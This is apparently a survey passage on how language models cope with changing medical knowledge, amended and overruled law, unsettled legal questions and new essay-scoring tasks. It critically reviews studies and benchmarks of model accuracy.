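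Language models' accuracy also depends on how a case is described. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 members of the public. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the prepared text. When people described the same scenarios in their own words, the figure was below 34.5%. The medical content was the same, but the descriptions came from ordinary people rather than examiners, so this is close to pure covariate shift. A doctor would presumably give a fuller account than a lay person, so accuracy should fall less in professional use.

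### When the patient's condition changes

An assessment also has to change as a patient gets better or worse. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models do this, using the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day, both from the current measurements alone and with its previous estimate added.

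Adding the previous estimate made the new estimate from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The model's average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Seven other open models also did worse on average, by about 0.4 to 3.5 points.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the current measurements fixed and made up the previous estimate. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some influence is reasonable when an earlier assessment reflects measurements that are no longer in view, but these invented estimates contained no information about the patient. When the researchers instead kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the measurements, strong signs of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this difference arises because low estimates have more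 room to rise than to fall, but the imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for that. A recovering patient could therefore keep a high risk score for too long.

Warning Qwen3-8B that its previous estimate might be wrong or outdated did not solve the problem. The model relied on that estimate a little less, but its average error rose slightly. Based on the main experiment, the simplest remedy is to ask for a new estimate each time without including the old one.

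These models were poor at the task to begin with. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of about 0.54, hardly better than guessing, and none of the eight models had more than 32 billion parameters. A model that can barely identify which patients will deteriorate has little basis for revising a prediction, so the effects may differ in size in a leading model. There is some evidence that leading models have the same weakness. Sivanathan and colleagues cite McCoy and colleagues (2025), who gave leading models of that time new information about a case and asked how it changed the assessment. The models did worse than senior doctors, were overconfident and rarely answered that the new information made no difference.

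### When medical knowledge changes

The right answer for an ordinary patient can change over time, which is called concept shift. In 2011, a review from Cochrane, a respected series that pools evidence on medical questions, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. An updated review in 2019 concluded that they may help a little. A model trained on both reviews may give either answer.

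Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, which make up a test called MedChangeQA. A model must classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or insufficient. The researchers tested eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, without letting them look anything up. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers.

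Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but the numbers support this only weakly. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. A model's tendency to favor one verdict could also explain much of the range. "Insufficient" was the old verdict for 46% of the questions and is the current one for 31%, so a cautious model that always gave that answer would match the old verdicts more often, while a model that always answered "supported" would match the current ones more often, because that verdict went from 30% to 43%. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the current ones, mostly by small margins, and the other two matched the current ones better.

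Their evidence on the cause is more convincing. The training data for one of the models, OLMo 2, is public, so the researchers could count the mentions of each review. Older reviews appear more often because other websites have had longer to repeat them. A model may learn the old conclusion better simply because that conclusion appears more often in its training data, just as BLOOM learned trivia facts through repetition.

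*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) later found nearly the opposite pattern for clinical guidelines. When asked what guidelines recommended in a given year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded versions as on current ones. The two results are compatible if models learn mainly one version of each recommendation, usually the one that appears most often in the training text. That may be the current version for a famous guideline and the old one for an obscure review.

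In practice, a hospital would give the model the current guideline through retrieval. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether that is enough. They collected 1,709 changes from successive versions of clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline. Each model wrote an updated recommendation, and GPT-5 scored the result in three ways.

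| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, was the best of the 14 models, but about 8% of its recommendations were clinically wrong even when it was given the new guideline. Larger versions of the same model generally wrote better recommendations, but none significantly narrowed the gap between how often a model recognised a change and how often it included the whole change in its recommendation. The larger of the two Mistral models included the whole change no more often than the smaller one. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 to 37 points for the open models.

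The last column uses a demanding standard. Many incomplete answers leave out a minor detail, while others drop a condition that decides which patients should get the treatment. Two doctors checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample chosen to include many failures, and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3% of answers when a guideline revision had added a new recommendation, but in nearly 11% when the revision had only made an existing one stronger or weaker. A doctor checking a model's summary of a revised guideline should therefore look most carefully at recommendations that seem almost the same as before.

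### Hard cases, real records and rare diseases

The results so far come mostly from tests designed to expose weaknesses. Language models have done much better on whole diagnostic problems, sometimes outperforming doctors.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that directs a language model to act as a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short description of the patient and had to request every further finding or test, which a second model supplied from the case report. With OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and in 85.5% with a more expensive setting. Twenty-one experienced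 doctors averaged 20%.

This bears directly on the weakness that Rao and colleagues reported, because a system that couldn't form a sensible list of possible diagnoses would not have requested the right information. Rao's team had switched off reasoning, which probably explains part of the difference. The panel added little accuracy, since o3 alone reached about 79%, but it cut the cost of the tests by more than two thirds.

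The comparison was not entirely fair to the doctors, who were generalists working without colleagues, books or search engines on cases that the journal had picked because they were hard even for specialists. The models may also have done well because they had read some of the published cases. To check this, the Microsoft team set aside the 56 most recent cases, many published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the system did about as well on those.

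Real hospital records almost entirely avoid the problem of published answers. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) in *Science* that compared OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, with senior doctors on real emergency cases. Judges who did not know which answers came from the model scored it higher at every stage, including the first assessment. Sivanathan and colleagues object that the model was not significantly better at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and that it worked from notes clinicians had already written and tidied. The second objection is serious for a system that patients use alone, but less so for decision support, where a clinician normally writes the notes.

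A bigger worry with unfamiliar patients is that studies may leave them out. In a study by Saenz and colleagues (2026) of an automated primary care service, also described by Sivanathan and colleagues, the system's main diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. That figure covers only the cases in which the system was confident enough, and agreement in the rest was 87.0%. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a broad, uncertain set of possible diagnoses, who are the most likely to be unlike anything in the training data.

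The leading models of autumn 2025 did well on rare diseases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested models on one case of each of 40 rare bone and joint conditions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. With so few cases, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. None of the studies in this section tested the flagship models of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Language models have improved quickly in other areas, so the 2025 results are more likely to understate than overstate how well these newer models would diagnose such cases.

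A language model may be familiar with a disease that doctors rarely see. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a condition that a family doctor sees once in a career may have hundreds of case reports in the training text. Hospitals often see patients like an 84-year-old with heart failure, early dementia, nine prescriptions and a vague complaint of feeling unwell, but journals have little reason to publish such a case. The training text may therefore lack that exact combination of illnesses and drugs, and tests based on rare diseases or published puzzles would not show how a model handles it.

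## Can legal systems follow changing law and answer questions without precedent?

A legal question can be hard for a decision-support system because the law has changed or because the law has not settled it. When the law has changed, anyone can look up the right answer, but most of the text the system learned from gives the old one. This is concept shift, since the same facts now lead to a different result. Access to current documents largely solves this problem. It helps much less when no rule or earlier case settles the question, because no document contains the answer. Lawyers may even disagree about whether such a question has a right answer.

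### A tenant's email

Before 2025, a German tenant had to object to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only "text form", which includes email. Suppose a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant emails an objection on 20 February, and the landlord rejects it because it has no handwritten signature. The objection is valid, although it would not have been under the old rule.

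The example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a test of 312 questions on six German statutes. A language model compared successive versions of each provision and wrote questions whose answers were meant to depend on the version. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked 697 of these questions and rejected more than half, some because the amendment had changed only the wording and others because both versions led to the same result.

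Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, which is later than the knowledge cutoffs of both models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. A legal expert independently marked 192 answers from across the whole test, and the two sets of marks correlated closely (0.85).

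Without any sources, ChatGPT-5.1 earned a perfect mark for the outcome on 40% of these questions. It earned no perfect marks for reasoning, but it did get some partial credit, with an average mark of about 0.2. The 40% is weaker than it looks because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and guessing would get about half of those right. A model that consistently applied the repealed rule would do worse than guessing.

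The researchers instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. They supplied no texts in this part of the test, so a model that strictly followed the instructions would have declined every question. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none of the 115 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22. Most of the answers rested on repealed law, and a lawyer would have had no warning of this.

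### Filtering the law by date

Prior and colleagues then added retrieval with a date filter. For the tenant's question, it works like this:

1. A simple text-matching program finds the date in the question, February 2025.
2. The system discards every version of every provision that was not in force on that date. The version of section 574b that required a signature expired on 31 December 2024, so only the "text form" version remains.
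3. The language model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
4. The system searches what is left of that statute. In one variant, it converts the question and the provisions into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and picks the six closest passages. In the other, the model reads the table of contents and chooses.
5. The system adds the full text of the chosen provisions to the question, and the model answers.

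Retrieval never returns the repealed version, so the model doesn't have to distinguish it from similar text that is current. The table gives the share of questions with a perfect mark for the outcome. The last column is for the variant that picks the closest passages, and the variant with the table of contents did about as well.

| Questions | Model | No sources | Web search | Date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
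| Law changed after cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law changed after cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Old law applies | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old law applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| Old law applies | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 surprisingly little, even though the amended statutes were online. With web search, it earned a perfect mark for applying the right version on 17% of the questions, compared with 75% with the date filter. One likely reason is that the model could answer without searching, and little would prompt a search if it had been trained on the signature rule but not on the amendment.

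Even when given the right text, ChatGPT-5.1 earned a perfect mark for reasoning on only half the questions. Most of its other answers must have been close to right, because the average marks with the filter were between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion. That is probably good enough for a lawyer who needs a draft to check, but it is not good enough for someone who wants to copy the argument into a letter.

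### Today's law on old facts

Courts usually judge events by the law in force when they happened, so a system that always applies the newest version will also make mistakes. In another of the German questions, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 allows the police to order such samples themselves. In a third question, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, so the company can't recover the full loss, although it could under the present cap of €1.5 million.

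Newer training data doesn't help models answer questions about old law and may even hurt. Web search has a related weakness, since it tends to find the current version of a statute. When Prior and colleagues split the old-law questions at October 2014, answers based on web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on later cases than on earlier ones. Without web search, the difference was about 0.05 and could have been due to chance, so there is little evidence that the models themselves are biased toward new law.

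Questions that combine several provisions, some amended and some not, were somewhat harder. On these, ChatGPT-5.2's share of perfect outcomes with the date filter fell from 73% to 57%. But it declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions and got 75% of the rest right. Declining to answer is better than confidently applying the wrong version of a provision.

The filter needs a date, which every test question included but a busy lawyer might leave out. Some cases also have several dates. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January 2025, a filter that used the date of the notice would have supplied the repealed version. Deciding which date counts is a legal question, and legislatures often write special rules for cases that straddle an amendment. The makers of the British Nationality Act program had similar trouble with facts that depended on a date.

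Someone also has to maintain the database. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of its past statutes, so the researchers used a private website. If the database is a month behind, the filter will present a repealed provision as the law in force.

### When the retrieved text is wrong

Retrieval moves the risk from the model's memory to the retrieved documents. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a bad document can do. Their test, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it outright or extending how long it stays in force. The acts date from 1953 to 2025.

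Each model answered from memory, then with the two relevant acts, and then with altered versions of them. The alterations might change an act's effective date or the countries it covered, and they suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to ignore text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | From memory | With the right acts | With altered acts |
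|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes when given the right acts, so it has little difficulty working out the effect of a repeal. When given altered acts, it did far worse than it had from memory. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, scored 54% from memory but 36% when only a fifth of the passages were altered.

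Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to whatever looks authoritative, which seems harsh. A lawyer given a forged copy of a regulation with the wrong date would probably give the wrong answer too, unless she remembered the real date or looked it up, and the models could not look anything up. Date-filtered retrieval also depends on models reading the supplied text faithfully. Llama 3.1 resisted the altered acts best but made the least use of the genuine ones.

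The study's two broader conclusions are weaker. Molfetta and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, but four of their seven models scored lower with misleading text on medical questions than on legal ones. They also argue that larger models are more easily misled, but GPT-OSS 120B and 20B scored almost the same with altered acts, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better than Qwen3 4B. Whether or not these conclusions hold, a law firm has to make sure its documents are genuine and current, because it can't rely on the model to notice if they aren't.

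### Precedents that courts have overruled

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts can change the law by overruling their own earlier decisions. These changes are harder to track than an amended statute, which has a date and a new text, because the overruled opinion stays in the archives with its wording unchanged. Lawyers therefore use citators, services that list how later courts have treated a case. A language model could do part of this work if it could identify which precedents an opinion overruled.

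*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether language models can identify overruled precedents. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name every case it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. Three weaker models scored between 1% and 33%.

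Some errors were omissions. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and one answer named only one of them. In other errors, the model picked a case that the opinion merely mentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite even answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case that the opinion doesn't cite.

GPT-5 did worse on older opinions, getting 82% right for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882. The 35% is a rough estimate because the early group has just 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less, from 75% to 65%. Nineteenth-century judges wrote and cited differently, and their style is probably rare in the training data.

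The researchers also asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, which was always true. GPT-5 answered "true" for 178 pairs, "false" for 55 and "unknown" for three. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" for 100, "false" for five and "unknown" for 131. Which model did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, GPT-5 leads by 123 to 95. If a wrong answer loses three points, as it would under a confidence threshold of 75%, Gemini leads by 85 to 13.

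When the question was reversed to say that the older case had overruled the newer one, both models correctly answered "false" every time. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand simple chronology but not the legal reasoning. But "false" was always the right answer, so the result may not show even an understanding of chronology. Another model, Qwen3, rejected 97% of the reversed statements but accepted only 1% of the true ones, so its high score is weak evidence that it understands chronology. All these models date from 2025. The failures are still notable because the text contained the answer each time.

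### Vehicles in the park

Amendments and overrulings replace one answer with another. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of questions the law has not yet answered. In a 1958 article, he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A dictionary won't settle this, because whoever made the rule didn't decide it.

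Hart argued that every general rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this the open texture of law and said it arises because legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, might have been written long before electric scooters existed. Hart thought that existing law doesn't dictate the result in a penumbral case, so the judge has to choose, and the decision makes new law. The judge may still have good reasons for the choice, such as the ban's purpose of keeping the park quiet.

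Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, disagreed. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are already part of the law, so judges still have law to apply when no rule settles a case.

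In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and skill. Hercules finds the set of principles that best fits and justifies all past statutes and decisions, then uses it to decide the new case. Dworkin held that the result is the right answer, even if ordinary judges disagree about it and can't prove it. One objection is that two judges with different political values could each construct a convincing justification of the same past law. Dworkin replied that disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer, and that judges in hard cases argue as though there were one. The dispute depends on whether anything beyond a judge's own values could make one justification better than another.

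The dispute affects how researchers should score a legal system. If Hart is right, "the law does not settle this" is a correct answer to a question in the penumbra, and an evaluator should give credit for recognising that and for setting out the considerations on each side. Marking the system against the later court decision would then measure how well it predicts judges' decisions. Such predictions are useful to a client, but it is better to score them by asking for a probability and checking calibration over many cases.

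If Dworkin is right, a system that stops at "unsettled" hasn't finished its task, and an evaluator can mark its conclusion as wrong. But the court's decision is only evidence of the right answer, since courts make mistakes. Under both Hart's view and Dworkin's, an evaluator has to grade the argument as well as the outcome. The two views differ most over a well-argued answer that contradicts the court, which may deserve full marks on Hart's view but on Dworkin's means that either the system or the court is wrong.

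### Distinguishing a precedent

Lawyers with a new question usually argue from the closest earlier cases. The side a precedent hurts then tries to distinguish it by showing that the facts differ in a way that matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) broke this skill into three stages and tested each on invented trade-secret cases.

Suppose a company sues a rival for copying a secret process. In the closest precedent, the secret's owner had described it at a trade fair, and the owner lost. The new plaintiff never did this, but it did reveal the process to the rival during negotiations. The rival can downplay the difference between the cases, because both disclosures suggest that the owner failed to guard the secret. If the new plaintiff had told nobody, the difference would be much harder to downplay.

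The study defines a case as a list of standard facts, called factors, each favouring one side. A distinction is either a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the side that lost the precedent and appears only in the new case. A diagram links factors to broader concerns, such as whether the owner protected the secret, and marks each link as strong or weak. A weak link doesn't count if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to the same concern.

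In the trade fair example, the factor missing from the new case favoured the side that won the precedent. That distinction can be emphasised if no other factor in the new case gives that side effective support on some related concern, and downplayed if another factor does. A factor may bear on several concerns, so a distinction can sometimes be both emphasised and downplayed. It is significant only if it can be emphasised and can't be downplayed.

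In the first stage, the models listed all the distinctions between two cases, and every model scored 100%. In the second, they decided whether a given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 65% and 92%. In the third, they had to list all the significant distinctions, and scores fell to between 11% and 34%.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, since one wrong entry makes the whole list wrong. Qwen3's reasoning version judged single distinctions correctly 79% of the time, so if a pair of cases has four distinctions, it should get all four right about 38% of the time. It scored 34% in the third stage. But GPT-5 judged 92% of single distinctions correctly, which gives about 72% by the same calculation, and it scored below Qwen3. GPT-5 evidently had trouble keeping track of the whole analysis.

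Zhang and colleagues also found that models reasoned for longer when they were wrong. In the second stage, GPT-5 used 45% more text on wrong answers than on right ones. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because harder problems would lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. A version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored only 30% in the second stage and 0% in the third, so reasoning helped.

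These scores measure how well models follow a complicated set of formal rules, which is only part of legal argument. A small conventional program computed all the correct answers, and a legal research system could call such a program. Deciding which facts matter is harder in practice. The factor list is fixed, like MYCIN's list of organisms, so the test can't include a kind of fact that no trade-secret case has raised before.

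### Forecasting the Strasbourg court

Real judgments are closer to the problem Hart and Dworkin argued about. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the rights in the European Convention. In cases under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, it asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether national law allowed the interference, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The last test is open-textured, and careful lawyers can easily disagree about it.

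Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of Article 10 cases published since April 2025 and asked for an assessment and a decision. The main results cover 22 cases. With minimal guidance, the model agreed with the Court in 82% of them. It agreed in 77% when it followed a step-by-step method written by a legal expert, and in the same share when it followed a method it had drawn from the Court's guide. The Court found a violation in 77% of these cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have agreed with it in 77%.

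This doesn't show that the model lacks skill. The difference between 77% and 82% is a single case, and the Court found no violation in only five of the 22 cases, which is too few to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The test may also have been too easy, because the facts came from the Court's finished judgments. Some of those judgments may have been in the model's training data, since its knowledge cutoff was August 2025.

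GPT-5.4 made errors in assessing *Tergek v. Türkiye*, in which prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that national law allowed this, partly because neither side disputed it, and found the restriction proportionate because staff could not reasonably search large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's answer gave weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. It described the facts as strongly supporting a finding of unlawfulness but never firmly reached that conclusion, and it missed the difficulty of searching the pages. However, the model's input did not include the parties' arguments, which would have shown that they agreed on the law.

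Three senior law students rated the completeness of each step in the model's assessments, with averages between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5. These good marks fit poorly with the study's conclusion that the reasoning was "substantively shallow", which is based more on examples like *Tergek*. The students found the necessity step weakest, as expected if open texture is the difficulty.

The correlation between better reasoning and more accurate forecasts was only 0.08. On Hart's view, this is unsurprising, because good arguments in the penumbra can support either side. But most of the ratings were close to the top of the scale, and this lack of variation could also explain the low correlation.

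Raina and colleagues also had three language models grade the assessments. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33), whereas the automated marks in the German test matched the expert's well. The comparison is imperfect because the students' own exact ratings also varied, but it suggests that a language model grades more reliably when a question has a definite answer than when it must judge the quality of an argument.

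None of these was a case of first impression, meaning one that raises a question no court in the jurisdiction has decided. Article 10 has extensive case law, and the researchers gave the model the list of precedents that the Court cited. A more direct test would use cases decided after the model's knowledge cutoff in which the court called the question new, and would give the model only the parties' filings.

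### Where the newest models stand

Most of the experiments above used models from 2025 or early 2026, but several public rankings cover newer ones. Vals AI's *LegalBench* page ranks models on a large collection of openly available legal reasoning tasks. Its *Legal Research Bench* uses questions about US law written by practising lawyers, and each model has up to three hours to answer using web and case-law search.

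Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished piece of work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). For example, one task is to report which of a company's contracts a takeover would affect. Two testing firms, Vals AI (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*) and Artificial Analysis (*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*), run LAB on Harvey's 120 private tasks.

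| Test | Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 1 October | Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | Correct answers |
| Legal Research Bench | 5 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | Answers that meet every requirement |
| LAB, run by Vals AI | 19 November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | Tasks that meet every requirement |
| LAB, run by Artificial Analysis | Early December | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | The same, with no serious hallucination |

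LegalBench no longer separates good models from very good ones. The top 38 models are within five points of each other, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is less than three points behind the leader. The tasks are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

The research questions are more informative about changing law because Vals AI labels those that depend on whether a rule is still good law. Across the models in its breakdown, 27.3% of answers to these questions met every requirement, close to the 28.4% for all questions, so models with search tools had little extra difficulty with law that had changed. The figure fell to 20.7% when a question required them to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree, and every model did worse on these questions than on the others. These questions have agreed answers, but they are the closest the current rankings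 come to testing unsettled law.

The breakdown lists 14 models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, is now only 25th in the full ranking. Models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 did better on questions about whether a rule still holds (55%) than on the whole test (42%), while GPT-5.5 did worse (31% against 40%). Newer models are not always better at research. GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

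The low LAB scores come largely from the all-or-nothing rule. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements in the Vals AI run. If misses were independent, a model with that rate would meet every requirement on 27% of tasks with about 35 requirements each. A supervising lawyer would therefore often receive a document with only one or two gaps, and would have to find them. LAB provides all the documents, and Vals AI runs it without internet access, so it tests careful work more than knowledge of recent law.

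Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a serious hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the requirements, more than the leader's 94.4%, but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. Astra for Law averaged 0.03. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that it is a version of OpenAI's model for legal research, first launched in September.

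Among the November flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3% in the Vals AI run and 15.0% in the Artificial Analysis run, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.0% and 7.2%. The two runs use different graders and rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but Astra scored well above Fable in both.

These rankings don't include lawyers, so a score of 56% or 27% can't show that a model is worse than a junior associate, who might also miss a requirement. In an earlier comparison, both specialised legal systems and general models matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research questions, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

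EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a November 2026 test of how well AI models help people without a lawyer. Vals AI and the organisation NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 civil legal problems in six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest, with 76.4% of the available marks, which Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* page also lists. No model reached the 80% that Vals AI had set as the standard for a dependable first contact.

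The models met 78% to 87% of the requirements for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific local service, such as a legal aid office or a court's self-help centre. Most of them gave a national directory instead, so the person still has to find the office that serves their area. Details of local services are rare in training data, as are those of one town's housing by-law. They also change when an office moves or closes.

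## How do educational systems judge unusual answers, new tasks and changed cohorts?

An essay's grade is partly a matter of judgement. Two trained teachers often give the same essay different marks, so researchers can only check how closely essay-scoring software matches human markers. Schools also use software to work out why a pupil made a mistake and to predict how well pupils will do.

### How machines learn to mark

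An essay-scoring program learns to predict marks by training on essays that people have already marked, usually hundreds or thousands of answers to the same task. Older programs measure features such as spelling, sentence variety and vocabulary, while newer ones are neural networks that learn from the text directly.

The standard measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀

D is the average squared difference between the machine's mark and the human mark for the same essay. D₀ is the average squared difference over all possible pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, which is what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Here are two machines and a teacher marking the same four essays:

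| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | D | D₀ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Machine A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Machine B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.10 |

Machine B matches the teacher on three essays and machine A matches on only two, but B's kappa is far lower because B gives the best essay the lowest mark. This kappa squares each error, so B's three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error.

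In a large test, a single bad error barely changes kappa. If the test has 1,000 essays and D₀ is again 2.5, giving a 1 to an essay that deserves a 6 adds 25/1,000 to D and lowers kappa by about 0.01. If the pupil's satirical dialogue is the only one of its kind, a scorer can get an excellent kappa whatever mark it gives the dialogue.

### A new essay task

An essay scorer trained on one task may learn cues that don't apply to the next. Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025), in *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, give the example of a task called "The Face on Mars", where words such as "aliens" may help a program mark the essays but are no use for marking essays about phones at school.

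In two collections of essays by American pupils, programs trained on one task did worse on other tasks. In the first collection, their average kappa was 0.75 on new essays for the same task and 0.60 on the other tasks. In the second, kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.44.

A program by Bexte and colleagues compares two essays and estimates the difference between their marks. To mark a new essay, it compares the essay with 25 that people have marked and averages the results. Bexte and colleagues trained it on pairs of essays from different tasks, rather than the usual pairs from the same task, so that it would have to rely on qualities that good essays share, such as a logical structure. In the most extreme case, this raised kappa on new tasks from 0.26 to 0.55.

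Both the pairing and the variety of tasks contributed to the gain. When the researchers mixed in more tasks but kept the amount of training data constant, programs trained on same-task pairs tended to get worse. With five or more tasks in the mix, programs trained on cross-task pairs did about as well on new tasks as those trained on same-task pairs did on familiar ones, or better.

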